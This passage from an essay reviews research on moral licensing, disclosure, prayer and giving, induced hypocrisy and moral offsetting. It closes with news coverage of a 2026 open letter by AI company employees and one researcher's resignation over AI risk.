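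Workers whose firm made a donation cheated more. At least a fifth more of them shirked their main duty, so if 10 in 100 would normally have shirked, at least 12 did. List and Momeni think the cause was moral licensing. They report that cheating rose more when they described the donation as made on the workers' behalf than when they described it as the firm's own, as we would expect if workers cheated because they felt they shared the credit.

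This experiment is some of the better evidence for licensing, because it involved real workers who had money at stake and didn't know they were in an experiment. It also fits the pooled studies, where licensing appeared when people had a chance to do wrong. But it fits badly with the idea that licensing needs an audience, since the workers were alone at their computers.

Other explanations are possible. Workers on low pay may have resented a donation that could have gone to them, perhaps more so because it was called a gift on their behalf. Or they may have thought that an employer with money to give away would not miss a little of it. To separate licensing from resentment, researchers could give workers a bonus of the same size and let them decide whether to donate it. Workers who chose to donate would have no reason to resent the firm, but comparing them with the rest would again mix the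 effect of donating with the character of people who donate. It would be better to compare everyone who got the choice with everyone who got the bonus and no mention of charity.

The experiment also measured harm to the employer, not to the charity. It shows that workers did their job less honestly, but it doesn't show whether they became less willing to help the charity themselves. Salaried staff may not react as these workers did, because someone who spends years at a company has colleagues who notice what she does and has more to lose than the fee for an hour's typing.

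An employer's good works can also change who applies for its jobs. In another field experiment, Hedblom, Hickman and List found that advertising a job as socially oriented attracted people who were more productive and did better work. An employer's charity could therefore bring in better workers and still make each of them somewhat more likely to cheat. Comparing charitable firms with other firms would show only the combined effect, so an honest workforce at a charitable firm does not prove that the charity kept its workers honest.

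## Statements of intention, disclosure and public advocacy

Many gestures consist only of words. A councillor promises to fight for the local library, a doctor tells a patient that he owns shares in a drug company, or a senator offers prayers after a shooting. When Rotella and colleagues collected experiments for *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, they counted stating a good intention as a good first act, just like doing or recalling a good deed. But words might also replace acts for reasons other than licensing, and at least one technique uses words to get people to act.

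### Announcing an intention

People's intentions predict their behaviour fairly well. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 between the two, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. This probably overstates their influence, since people who intend to exercise, for example, often already do. Experiments that change intentions are a better test, and *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pools 47 of them. According to Sheeran and Webb, a medium-to-large change in intentions changed behaviour by only d = 0.36.

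Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, argue that telling others about an intention can make people less likely to act on it. Someone who badly wants to be a lawyer looks for signs that she is becoming one. Studying is one such sign, and so is other people knowing that she intends to study. Once they know, she feels more like a lawyer and feels less need to study.

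All the students in the first three experiments wrote down an intention. The experimenter read some of these intentions and made sure the students meant them. She threw the other students' pages away or returned them unread, or the students dropped them anonymously into a box. The fourth experiment tested whether students who told a group about their intentions felt closer to their goal.

| Participants | Measure | Intention noticed | Intention not noticed |
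|---|---|---|---|
| 49 psychology students | Days in the next week on which they acted on it | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 30 law students | Minutes spent on practice cases | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| 29 aspiring clinical psychologists | Minutes spent watching a therapy session | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| 24 law students | How much they felt like a jurist, marked on a line | 4.2 | 3.1 |

These are small experiments. The third result is significant only in a one-sided test. Among the 13 students in that experiment who were most committed to clinical psychology, the difference was 11 minutes, or d = 2.96, which is implausibly large. The fourth experiment measured the feeling of being a jurist but not how much work people did, so none of the four shows that the feeling made people do less. No one seems to have published a large direct replication.

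Gollwitzer's experiments also had no group that stated no intention at all. Students whose intention was noticed may have done less than those whose intention was ignored, but still more than if nobody had asked them. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, found that asking people about their intentions slightly increased the behaviour, with an average effect of 0.24 across 116 published tests. So the experiments don't show that people would do more if they kept quiet and made no plans.

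By contrast, Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017), in *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change*, pooled a much larger body of experiments and found that setting a goal worked better when people did it publicly. The two findings may be compatible, because Gollwitzer's theory covers only goals about who one wants to be. Announcing that she will fight for the library gives our councillor some of what she wants if her goal is to be known as a defender of libraries, but brings her no closer to her goal if she mainly wants the library to stay open.

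### Disclosing a conflict of interest

A doctor who tells his patient that he owns shares in a drug company gives the patient useful information. He may also feel freer to recommend the company's drugs because he has warned the patient. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this possibility in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

In one experiment, guessers estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers, who had a better look, each suggested a figure. The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the guess was and others according to how high it was. Half of the second group knew that the guesser would be told how they were paid. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24, so disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration.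 Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they ended up worse off than guessers who didn't know about it.

The advisers may have exaggerated because they felt licensed, or because they expected guessers to discount their advice. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell some advisers that guessers usually ignore the warning. Advisers who exaggerate only to offset the discount would then stop, while those who feel licensed because guessers have been warned would have no reason to stop.

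Even if this was moral licensing, it was an unusual case, because the researchers decided whether to disclose the conflict of interest. The advisers had done nothing good that could earn them moral credits. The explanation would have to be closer to moral credentials, since the warning makes the same exaggerated advice seem fairer.

The result hasn't held up in every setting. Ismayilov and Potters tested a similar game and reported their finding in the title of their 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. A doctor who expects to tell every patient about his shares may sell them. Disclosure seems most likely to backfire when the adviser can't get rid of the conflict or doesn't intend to.

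### Prayers and donations

American politicians often respond to disasters and shootings with "thoughts and prayers", which critics call an excuse for doing nothing. In *Thoughts and Prayers* (2020), the economist Linda Thunström tested whether praying for hurricane victims reduces donations to them.

Her theory doesn't need moral licensing. In slightly simplified form, a donor with $5 chooses the donation d that maximises

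(5 − d) + g(d) + α × v(b + d)

The first term is the money she keeps, and g(d) is the pleasure she gets from giving. The last term is how well off she thinks the victims are, v, multiplied by how much she cares about them, α. She believes her prayer has already given them help worth b dollars. Each further dollar of help does the victims less good than the one before, so a larger b makes a donation less worthwhile. If she gets no pleasure from giving itself, and praying doesn't make her care more, she reduces her donation by the full value of the prayer. For example, if she thinks the prayer is worth 75 cents to the victims, she gives 75 cents less, provided she was going to give at least that much.

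Praying might also make a donor care more and so give more. Thunström expected this effect to be small after a hurricane that had been in the news for weeks. She expected that thoughts would not reduce donations, because few people believe that thoughts help anyone. In her survey, 68% of Christians agreed that their prayers might relieve some of the recipient's distress, while only 22% of Christians and non-believers combined agreed that their thoughts might.

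She then ran three online experiments, asking some participants to pray for the victims or take a moment to think about them before deciding how much to donate.

| | No gesture | After thinking | After praying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians, up to $5 (Hurricane Harvey) | $1.98 | $2.38 | $1.23 |
| Atheists and agnostics, up to $5 (Hurricane Harvey) | $1.75 | $1.94 | not asked |
| Christians, up to $5 (Hurricane Florence) | $2.06 | not asked | $1.51 |
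| Christians, 50 cents or nothing (Hurricane Florence) | 46% gave | 48% gave | 52% gave |

In the first experiment, prayer lowered Christians' donations by about 0.36 standard deviations, while the small increase after thinking could easily be chance. The second also found lower donations after prayer, but the difference was significant only by a one-sided test. The third found no reduction. Thunström suggests that 50 cents may have been too little to matter, or that a small prayer makes a small donation more likely, as in the foot-in-the-door technique.

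Only the first of the three experiments is in a public registry. It took place three months after Harvey struck in August 2017, but its entry, *Do prayers crowd out donations?* (2018), dates from around New Year. The registration therefore can't show that Thunström settled on her analysis before she had the data.

The audit of licensing research that Donnelly presented almost certainly included this study, because she cites Thunström's paper and lists a replicated experiment that asked Christians either to pray or merely to consider the victims before donating. She names the studies that showed licensing or consistency on replication, and this one isn't among them, so its replication found no significant effect unless this was the one study her team left out of the count because its materials had changed meaning. That seems unlikely, since her example of such a change concerns statements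 about race.

In Thunström's original data, Christians who prayed gave $1.15 less than those who thought about the victims, an effect size of about 0.55. The replication would have had about 400 people under the audit's rule of using two and a half times the original sample. A sample that large has a nearly 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large, so a null result is strong evidence against an effect of the original size.

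In a preregistered follow-up to Thunström's earlier work, Shogren and Thunstrom (2019), in *Do people use thoughts and prayers as substitutes or complements*, planned to ask 299 people only for a donation and to let another 457 choose between donating, sending thoughts or prayers, and doing both. *Post-Registration Addendum for AEARCTR-0004724* (2025) reports that the option to send thoughts or prayers reduced donations and that the researchers have since rerun the experiment, but it gives no figures. This design is closer to real life, where people choose whether to pray. It also allows another explanation, because offering prayer as an alternative to money signals that giving no money is acceptable, which could lower donations even if praying itself had no effect.

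*Do prayers to private charities crowd out giving?* (James, 2026) describes a trial that could show whether licensing contributes to any drop in giving. Some Christians learn that one person or a hundred people have already prayed for the victims, and then decide how much to give. They haven't prayed themselves, so licensing couldn't easily explain it if they gave less. The trial registry doesn't yet contain results.

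None of this research tested a public statement like the senator's. Thunström's participants prayed alone at their computers, for 16 seconds on average, and nobody heard them. A public statement might lower donations more than private prayer did, or it might remind thousands of people that the victims need money.

### Induced hypocrisy

In a technique called induced hypocrisy, researchers have people urge others to do something and then remind them of the times they failed to do it themselves. Stone, Aronson and colleagues (1994) used it in *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms*. They asked 72 sexually active students to prepare a talk about safe sex. Half recorded the talk on video for use in high schools, and half of each group also went over their own failures to use condoms. Afterwards, each student could use some of the money they had earned to buy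 condoms at 10 cents each, with nobody watching. The percentages who bought any were:

| | Recalled their own lapses | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded the talk | 83% | 33% |
| Did not record it | 50% | 44% |

The theory behind this is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. A student who has only recorded the talk can go on thinking he follows his own advice, and one who has only recalled his lapses can tell himself he never claimed to be careful. A student who has done both can't easily believe either. He can't take back the video or change his past, so the easiest way to feel honest again is to start behaving as he told others to.

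Recording the talk alone didn't increase condom purchases. Of the students who only recorded it, 6 of 18 bought condoms, slightly fewer than the 8 of 18 who neither recorded it nor recalled their lapses. The evidence that both steps are needed is also thin. Of the students who did both, 15 of 18 bought condoms, compared with 9 of 18 who only recalled their lapses. That difference would not have been significant if one fewer student who did both had bought condoms.

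An earlier experiment was less favourable to the two-step theory. Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, asked swimmers to sign a poster urging others to take shorter showers, to answer questions about their own water use, or to do both. Swimmers who did neither showered for about 300 seconds on average, those who did only one for about 250, and those who did both for about 220. Signing the poster, a public gesture much like signing a petition, may therefore have produced most of the reduction on its own.

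Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019), in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, pooled 29 published and nine unpublished studies. They conclude that inducing hypocrisy works, but that recalling one's lapses can change both intentions and behaviour even without advocacy. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether dissonance was the cause, and guilt might explain the effect of recalled lapses just as well.

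Nobody seems to have published a multi-site replication of induced hypocrisy itself. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated an older dissonance experiment, in which people write an essay against their own views, with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Dissonance theory predicts that writers change their minds more when they feel free to refuse, but the study did not find this. Induced hypocrisy could still work for some other reason, but the result counts against dissonance, the usual explanation.

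People can also escape the discomfort without changing the behaviour that caused it. In *When Exemplification Fails* (1997), Stone, Wiegand and colleagues repeated the condom procedure but gave some students only the chance to donate to a homeless charity. Most of them donated, but when students could either donate or buy condoms, most bought condoms. People made to feel like hypocrites therefore seem to prefer fixing the problem itself, but will settle for an unrelated good deed if that is the only option. The original experiment had condoms available in the room, whereas someone who sees that she hasn't lived up to her own speech, but has no obvious way to put it right, may well do something easier.

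### If-then plans

People often mean what they say but then forget, put it off or miss the chance to act. To address this problem, Gollwitzer (2015) recommends if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, in *Setting One's Mind on Action*. Instead of deciding "I'll campaign for the library", a councillor would decide, "When I get home on Thursday, I'll ring the three members who haven't made up their minds." Getting home then reminds her to make the calls, and she doesn't have to decide again.

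In the first study in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (Gollwitzer and Brandstatter, 1997), students completed difficult projects about three times as often if they had planned when and where to work on them. This was only a correlation, and keener students may be more likely to plan. In the second study, the researchers asked everyone to write a report about Christmas Eve soon afterwards, and told half of them to decide when and where they would write it. About seven in ten of the planners sent it in on time, compared with about a third of the others. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests found an average effect size of 0.65.

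Large field experiments on planning have found smaller effects. In *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) had callers ask some voters before the 2008 Pennsylvania primary when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. These calls raised turnout by about four percentage points among the people they reached. Calls that only asked whether people intended to vote had no clear effect. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) had gym members plan their visits, but the members didn't go more often. Plans seem to work better for a single act that is easy to overlook than for something a person has to keep doing for weeks.

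They also depend on a real intention. A better diary won't help if the councillor promised to defend the library only to please the audience.

### When a statement leads to action

No experiment has compared vague and specific statements, with and without a follow-up, to see which replace action. The evidence above does suggest some signs to look for.

If the councillor says "I'm deeply worried about the library", she can vote to close it a month later without contradicting herself. But if she says "I'll vote against any budget that cuts its opening hours", she knows that voting for such a budget would make her a hypocrite. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that stating intentions more specifically might counter the effect they found, partly because others can then check whether a person has done what she said. They also suggest if-then plans, but they tested neither remedy. Most of the intentions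 in their experiments were vague, such as making "the best possible use of educational opportunities in law".

Specific wording doesn't help much if there is nothing to do yet. The budget vote may be months away, and by then the promise may no longer feel pressing. If she adds "and on Thursday I'll ring the three undecided members", she has something to do this week, and her supporters can see early on whether she meant it.

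The library's supporters can applaud the councillor's speech, but one of them should ring her on Friday to ask whether she made her calls. In Gollwitzer's experiments, the experimenter noticed what students intended but gave them no reason to expect that she would hold them to it. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) pooled 138 experiments that got people to track their progress towards a goal. Tracking helped, and it helped more when people reported their results or made them public. An audience may therefore be more useful for hearing what people have done than what they intend to do.

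## When having done good does entitle a person to do less

Doing less after a good deed is sometimes not a lapse, although psychologists who study moral licensing usually treat it as one. Suppose a library supporter canvassed all last Saturday and stays at home this Saturday. A researcher could count her as licensing herself in an experiment, even though she may have done everything she ought to do. Psychological research can show whether people feel free to do less after a good deed, but not whether they are entitled to.

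A person can feel licensed to do less without being entitled to. People who draw on moral credits still see the later act as wrong, but think their earlier good deeds make up for it. Someone who is entitled to do less has nothing to make up for, because she isn't doing anything wrong.

### Duties that leave some latitude

Kant distinguished perfect duties, which we must always fulfil, from imperfect duties, which leave us some choice about when and how to fulfil them. He thought we must never lie, for example, but need to help others only some of the time. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* illustrates imperfect duties with a person who ought to help either Gail or Ben but doesn't have to help both. She does wrong if she helps neither, but once she has helped Gail, she may turn Ben down.

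Kant's readers disagree about how much latitude he meant to allow in deciding when to help others, but on any reading it has limits. If Ben is drowning and someone could easily pull him out, having helped Gail yesterday does not excuse her from saving him. The latitude makes most sense when the occasions for helping are more or less interchangeable, as canvassing sessions usually are.

The idea of a fair share gives a more definite answer to how much is enough. If the library campaign needs 300 hours of canvassing and has 60 supporters, each supporter's share is five hours. Someone who has done her five hours can decline a sixth without doing wrong.

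If only 20 of the 60 turn up, some philosophers would say that her share is still five hours, because the other 40 are to blame for the shortfall. Others would say that she should do more, perhaps up to fifteen hours, because the library will otherwise close. This stricter view is harder to reject when a life is at stake than when a library is. On both views, the hours she has already worked count towards what she owes.

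### Why harm is different

*The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (Broome, 2012) distinguishes duties of goodness, which require us to make the world better, from duties of justice, which we owe to particular people. To show that goodness isn't everything, Broome uses the well-known case of a surgeon who kills a healthy visitor and uses the visitor's organs to save five patients. More people survive, but the surgeon has wronged the visitor. Having saved fifty other patients that year wouldn't excuse the surgeon, since none of that was done for the visitor.

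Broome's figures for climate change show how much the two kinds of duty can differ. He estimates, very roughly, that a year of a rich person's emissions shortens other people's lives by one or two days in total. Cancelling those emissions costs a few hundred dollars, which a charity could use to cure somebody of tuberculosis and extend that patient's life by years or decades. A person who only wanted to do good should therefore keep emitting and give the money to the charity. Broome still thinks she ought to cancel her emissions, because she owes it to the people she would harm, and curing someone else doesn't help them.

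An abstract for a talk in the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2022) argues that nobody has to minimise the harm she does over her whole life, any more than she has to help at every opportunity. On this view, a person's other good acts can make a particular harm permissible. This is most plausible for small everyday risks, such as those of driving.

### The argument for moral offsetting

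Moral offsetting is the attempt to make up for a harmful act by doing something good. One argument that it can work has two premises:

1. The harmful act and its offset together leave nobody worse off than if the person had done neither.
2. It is permissible to do what leaves nobody worse off.

It follows that doing both is permissible.

The offset has to be something the person didn't already owe. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey discusses a case in which a town's residents pay a man to remove 100 units of a toxin from their river. He removes them, then goes boating and releases another 100. The level is back where it started, but he can't use the cleaning to excuse the boating, because he had already promised the residents a cleaner river.

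*The Offsetting Puzzle* sets out a different version of the argument, in which doing both acts is permissible if doing neither is permissible and doing both is better overall. This version allows some people to end up worse off as long as others gain more, so it covers many more cases but needs a much more controversial premise.

Which version applies depends on what the offset does for the victim. John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, distinguish four kinds, using the example of Hiroki, who drops a brick over Gemma's foot:

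| What the offset does | What Hiroki does |
|---|---|
| Prevents the harm | Catches the brick before it lands |
| Compensates the victim | Pays Gemma's hospital bills |
| Prevents similar harm to others | Gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet |
| Does some unrelated good | Gives to UNICEF |

Gemma's foot stays intact only if Hiroki catches the brick. If he breaks her foot, he owes it to her to pay her bills, but paying them doesn't make it all right to have dropped the brick. The two donations do nothing for Gemma.

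### Carbon emissions

Broome thinks carbon offsetting is like catching the brick. If a traveller's flight adds a tonne of carbon dioxide to the air and she has another tonne removed, she has added nothing, so she has harmed nobody. He insists this isn't compensation. William MacAskill takes the same view in *Doing Good Better*, writing that offsetting "prevents anyone from ever being harmed by your emissions". Foerster agrees in a later Vacchablogga blog post, *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019), and compares buying an offset to fixing a car's brakes before driving it.

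Critics have attacked both premises. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, denies both that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting and that only the net result matters morally. John and colleagues focus on the claim that nobody is worse off. The weather is chaotic, so adding gas over the Atlantic in May and removing it in the Congo in June will eventually change which storms occur. Some people who would have been safe if the traveller had stayed at home will lose their homes or die, while others will be spared.

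That seems to be right about the weather, but it may not matter morally. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity imagine a lottery in which one of a hundred people will suffer some harm. Just before the draw, somebody shakes the bag of tickets. She has almost certainly changed who will suffer, but everybody's chance is still one in a hundred, so she has imposed no risk on anyone. They think a traveller who emits and offsets in the right way is in the same position. But a boater who pollutes one river and cleans another puts the people downstream on the first river in more danger, and they can fairly complain.

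John and colleagues reply with the case of a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. Nobody ends up at greater risk, but she has clearly acted wrongly, so cancelling the added risk isn't always enough. However, the mercenary fired in order to kill people, whereas the traveller doesn't want her emissions to hurt anyone. A principle against intentional killing would rule out what the mercenary did but not what the traveller does, so I don't think the case settles the question for carbon emissions.

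The timing of the offset matters too, because gas can do harm before it is removed. Barry and Cullity start from Broome's estimate that a lifetime of emissions shortens other people's lives by about six months in total, and assume that the gas would otherwise stay in the air for over a thousand years. If offsets take effect a year late on average, the harm falls to about a thousandth of that, or four hours. They point out that we accept greater risks for the convenience of driving. Tank, in *Offsetting and Past Emissions*, argues that people also have to deal with what they emitted before they started offsetting, since that gas is still doing harm.

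The cheapest offsets raise a harder problem, because they pay for other people to emit less, for example by supplying efficient cooking stoves, rather than removing any gas. Barry and Cullity think this doesn't excuse the buyer. In one of their cases, which Berkey retells, a man pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a polluting boat trip and then takes an equally polluting trip himself. The river is no dirtier than if Ned had gone, but the man has only taken Ned's place as the polluter.

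Berkey agrees that this is wrong if nobody can clean the river, because the man is using Ned's bad intentions as an excuse. But suppose the man could have made his trip permissible by running an extractor for $100, and instead paid Ned $100 to stay at home. Berkey thinks the people downstream would then have much less to complain about. If he is right, paying for stoves is easier to defend when the buyer could have paid to remove the gas instead.

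### Eating meat and donating

Foerster's main example is Jeff, who believes eating meat is wrong because of the harm to animals. He works out that giving an extra $200 a year to animal charities would prevent as much harm as a year of his meat-eating causes. He would rather donate the money than be a vegetarian, so he eats meat and donates.

The premise that nobody is worse off is false here, at least for an ordinary donation, because Jeff's shopping leads farmers to raise more animals in bad conditions and his $200 helps different animals. So he needs the version of the argument that requires only that the world be better overall.

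If the overall total of good and harm is what matters, it is hard to explain why a donation to offset eating meat should go to animals. In *Can we offset immorality?*, Askell (2016) supposes that Jeff does 10 units of harm by eating a steak and 50 units of good by giving $50 to an animal charity. If a $30 gift to a charity for humans also does 50 units of good, it should offset the steak just as well. Anyone who finds this odd probably thinks that Jeff owes something to the animals in particular, which is a reason to doubt that the overall total is what matters.

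Those who care only about the total could also object that Jeff could give the $200 and not eat meat, which would be better than either eating meat and donating or giving up meat without donating. Askell replies that a view on which we must always do the best we can would also condemn an ordinary vegetarian who gives nothing extra. She adds that Jeff wouldn't make the donation if he gave up meat. If we judge his choice by what he would really do, eating meat and donating is at least as good as his alternative.

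On this reply, Jeff's unwillingness to give justifies his eating meat. John and colleagues think the reply could work only for someone who is nearly certain that he won't otherwise donate and who can't donate now. Jeff could donate now in a few minutes.

Even if the donation doesn't make eating meat permissible, Foerster thinks it might stop Jeff from being a worse person overall, depending partly on why he gives. If he only wants to clear his own record, he deserves no praise for the gift, so it can't make up for anything. If he also cares about animals, he deserves some praise. Foerster thinks an exceptionally good act, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, could outweigh the blame for eating meat even if the donor's motives were mostly self-regarding. But Jeff would still be wronging the animals, so he wouldn't be entitled to eat meat.

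### A murderer who saves two lives

Suppose a man kills a neighbour he hates and then gives enough to charity to save two strangers. The neighbour is worse off, so the argument that nobody is worse off can't justify the murder. On the other version of the argument, the murder is permissible because two lives saved outweigh one life lost. Most people will take this as proof that a better total doesn't always make an act permissible, and Broome's surgeon example already gave reason to think so.

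People who judge acts only by their consequences can still condemn a murderer who donates to offset the killing, and Askell suggests three reasons they could give. The murderer could almost certainly have done something better, such as donating without killing anyone. A society that let people offset their crimes with donations would be a terrible place to live. And someone willing to kill and then donate will probably do more harm in future. Askell finds these reasons compelling in practice, but it troubles her that they depend on how the world happens to be, so that in principle a large enough donation could still justify a murder.

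John and colleagues use this to argue against offsetting minor wrongs as well. If helping strangers can make up for some minor wrong, then a little more help should make up for a slightly worse one, and so on, until some amount makes up for murder. Since no amount does, they conclude that helping strangers can't make up even for the minor wrong.

I find this less convincing than their other arguments because it resembles the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap, or that there are no heaps. There may likewise be no sharp boundary between wrongs that are minor enough to offset and wrongs that aren't. The stronger reason to reject the murderer's excuse is that his donation does nothing for the man he killed, and this reason applies equally to minor wrongs against a particular person.

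### When the entitlement is real

A past good act entitles someone to help less if it fulfilled a duty that can be completed. Five hours of canvassing can fulfill a duty to do a fair share for the library. The duty not to harm people can't be completed, so having refrained from poisoning the river so far doesn't entitle anyone to start. A good act entitles someone to do something otherwise harmful only if it prevents that same harm, as removing the toxin does.

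By this standard, the first acts in many licensing experiments couldn't have entitled anyone to do less. Writing a flattering story about oneself or imagining an afternoon of volunteering doesn't fulfill any duty to help. And before correcting for publication bias, Ferguson and colleagues found licensing mainly when people had a chance to do wrong, where an unrelated good deed gives them no right to behave worse.

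A token gesture usually doesn't entitle a person to do less, because it doesn't fulfil her duty. If the campaign to keep a library open needs canvassers, a supporter who has signed the petition still owes as many hours as before. But if the council had promised to keep the library open once 5,000 people signed, her signature might be all she owed. She may do less if she has done what the cause needed from her, and occasionally an effortless gesture is enough.

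A supporter who signs a petition and then declines to canvass isn't necessarily doing wrong. Her signature doesn't excuse her from canvassing, but looking after her father every Saturday might, and so might having already given her share of time to a food bank.

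## What AI company staff have said and done about the risks of their work

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Six weeks later, one signatory resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave up shares by leaving.

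### Who signed the July letter

The copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The best-known signatory is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Several of his co-founders also signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The list also includes a recruiter and an account executive, who probably have little say in how fast anyone trains a model.

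Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes a rough count of how much of each workforce had signed by the first evening:

| Employer | Signatories | Employees, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and its AI lab DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is the least reliable, because the employee total seems to cover only DeepMind and some signatories work elsewhere in Google. Mowshowitz adds that senior people signed at much higher rates than these percentages, and that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

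### What the letter asks for

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't specify what the tools would be. It says that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The statement signed by AI company staff does not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, misses this and says that the signatories urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately describes a request for tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary.

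People with quite different views could sign because the request was modest. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that companies must coordinate to slow the race if humanity is to survive. Neither man promised to do anything differently by signing, and signers could go on training models without breaking their word.

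Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment.

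### A futile gesture or common knowledge

Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* calls the employees' letter a gesture that the signatories "must know is futile". The writer thinks the government should have stepped in before companies had billions of dollars at stake. He or she doubts that the current US administration would act or work with other countries, but says a growing number of security incidents might change that.

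John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He said the letter helps to establish common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate. A belief is common knowledge in a group when its members hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this. An engineer who wants her company to be ready to slow down may keep quiet if she thinks she is the only one. Once she sees that hundreds of colleagues and her chief executive have signed, she can raise the subject without seeming eccentric.

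Mowshowitz calls the open letter the most important in years, partly because it shows that support for preparing to slow down is stronger than he had thought. He wishes it were more explicit about the risk of human extinction, but he thinks its wording went about as far as it could without losing signatures.

Engadget and Schulman could both be right, since Engadget's objection is about whether Washington will act and Schulman's point is about what people in the industry know of each other's views. The evidence for Schulman's view is mixed. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told reporters that people in the industry had long been afraid of sounding too alarmist, so they had been keeping quiet before the letter. But the letter seems to have only partly changed that. When a researcher spoke publicly about extinction in September, one of his colleagues said they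 had all been saying the same thing privately.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

That researcher was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had spent three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He had signed the July letter, and on 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself.

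Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he lost them by leaving. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, and contrasts him with researchers who had resigned from Google over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he was worried about what competition would make it do later.

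An Anthropic researcher who decided to leave over fears of "uncontrollable" AI had moved to the company because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account based on the Wall Street Journal. He found its efforts sincere, but came to think that no company could responsibly build AI with broadly superhuman abilities unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

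Coxon also tried to explain why people who fear AI go on building it. In his view, many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in the risks. He thinks people at Anthropic understand them well, but expect everyone else to behave irresponsibly and conclude that they should get there first. In posts printed in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he appealed to researchers at other labs to use the moment to demand different terms.

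At a public conversation at Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he had kept his OpenAI shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said he liked money. He also said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic, since he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he didn't rule out going back to an AI company.

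A few days later, after ridicule on social media, he publicly promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. He hasn't said which ones, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He hasn't made the donation yet, and his shares may be hard to sell before OpenAI goes public, which it plans to do in 2027.

### What his colleagues did

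The Irish Times (2026) carried a New York Times report on the reaction inside the companies, based on interviews with a dozen employees. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, adding that this was good. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six of those interviewed said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Some employees joked they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

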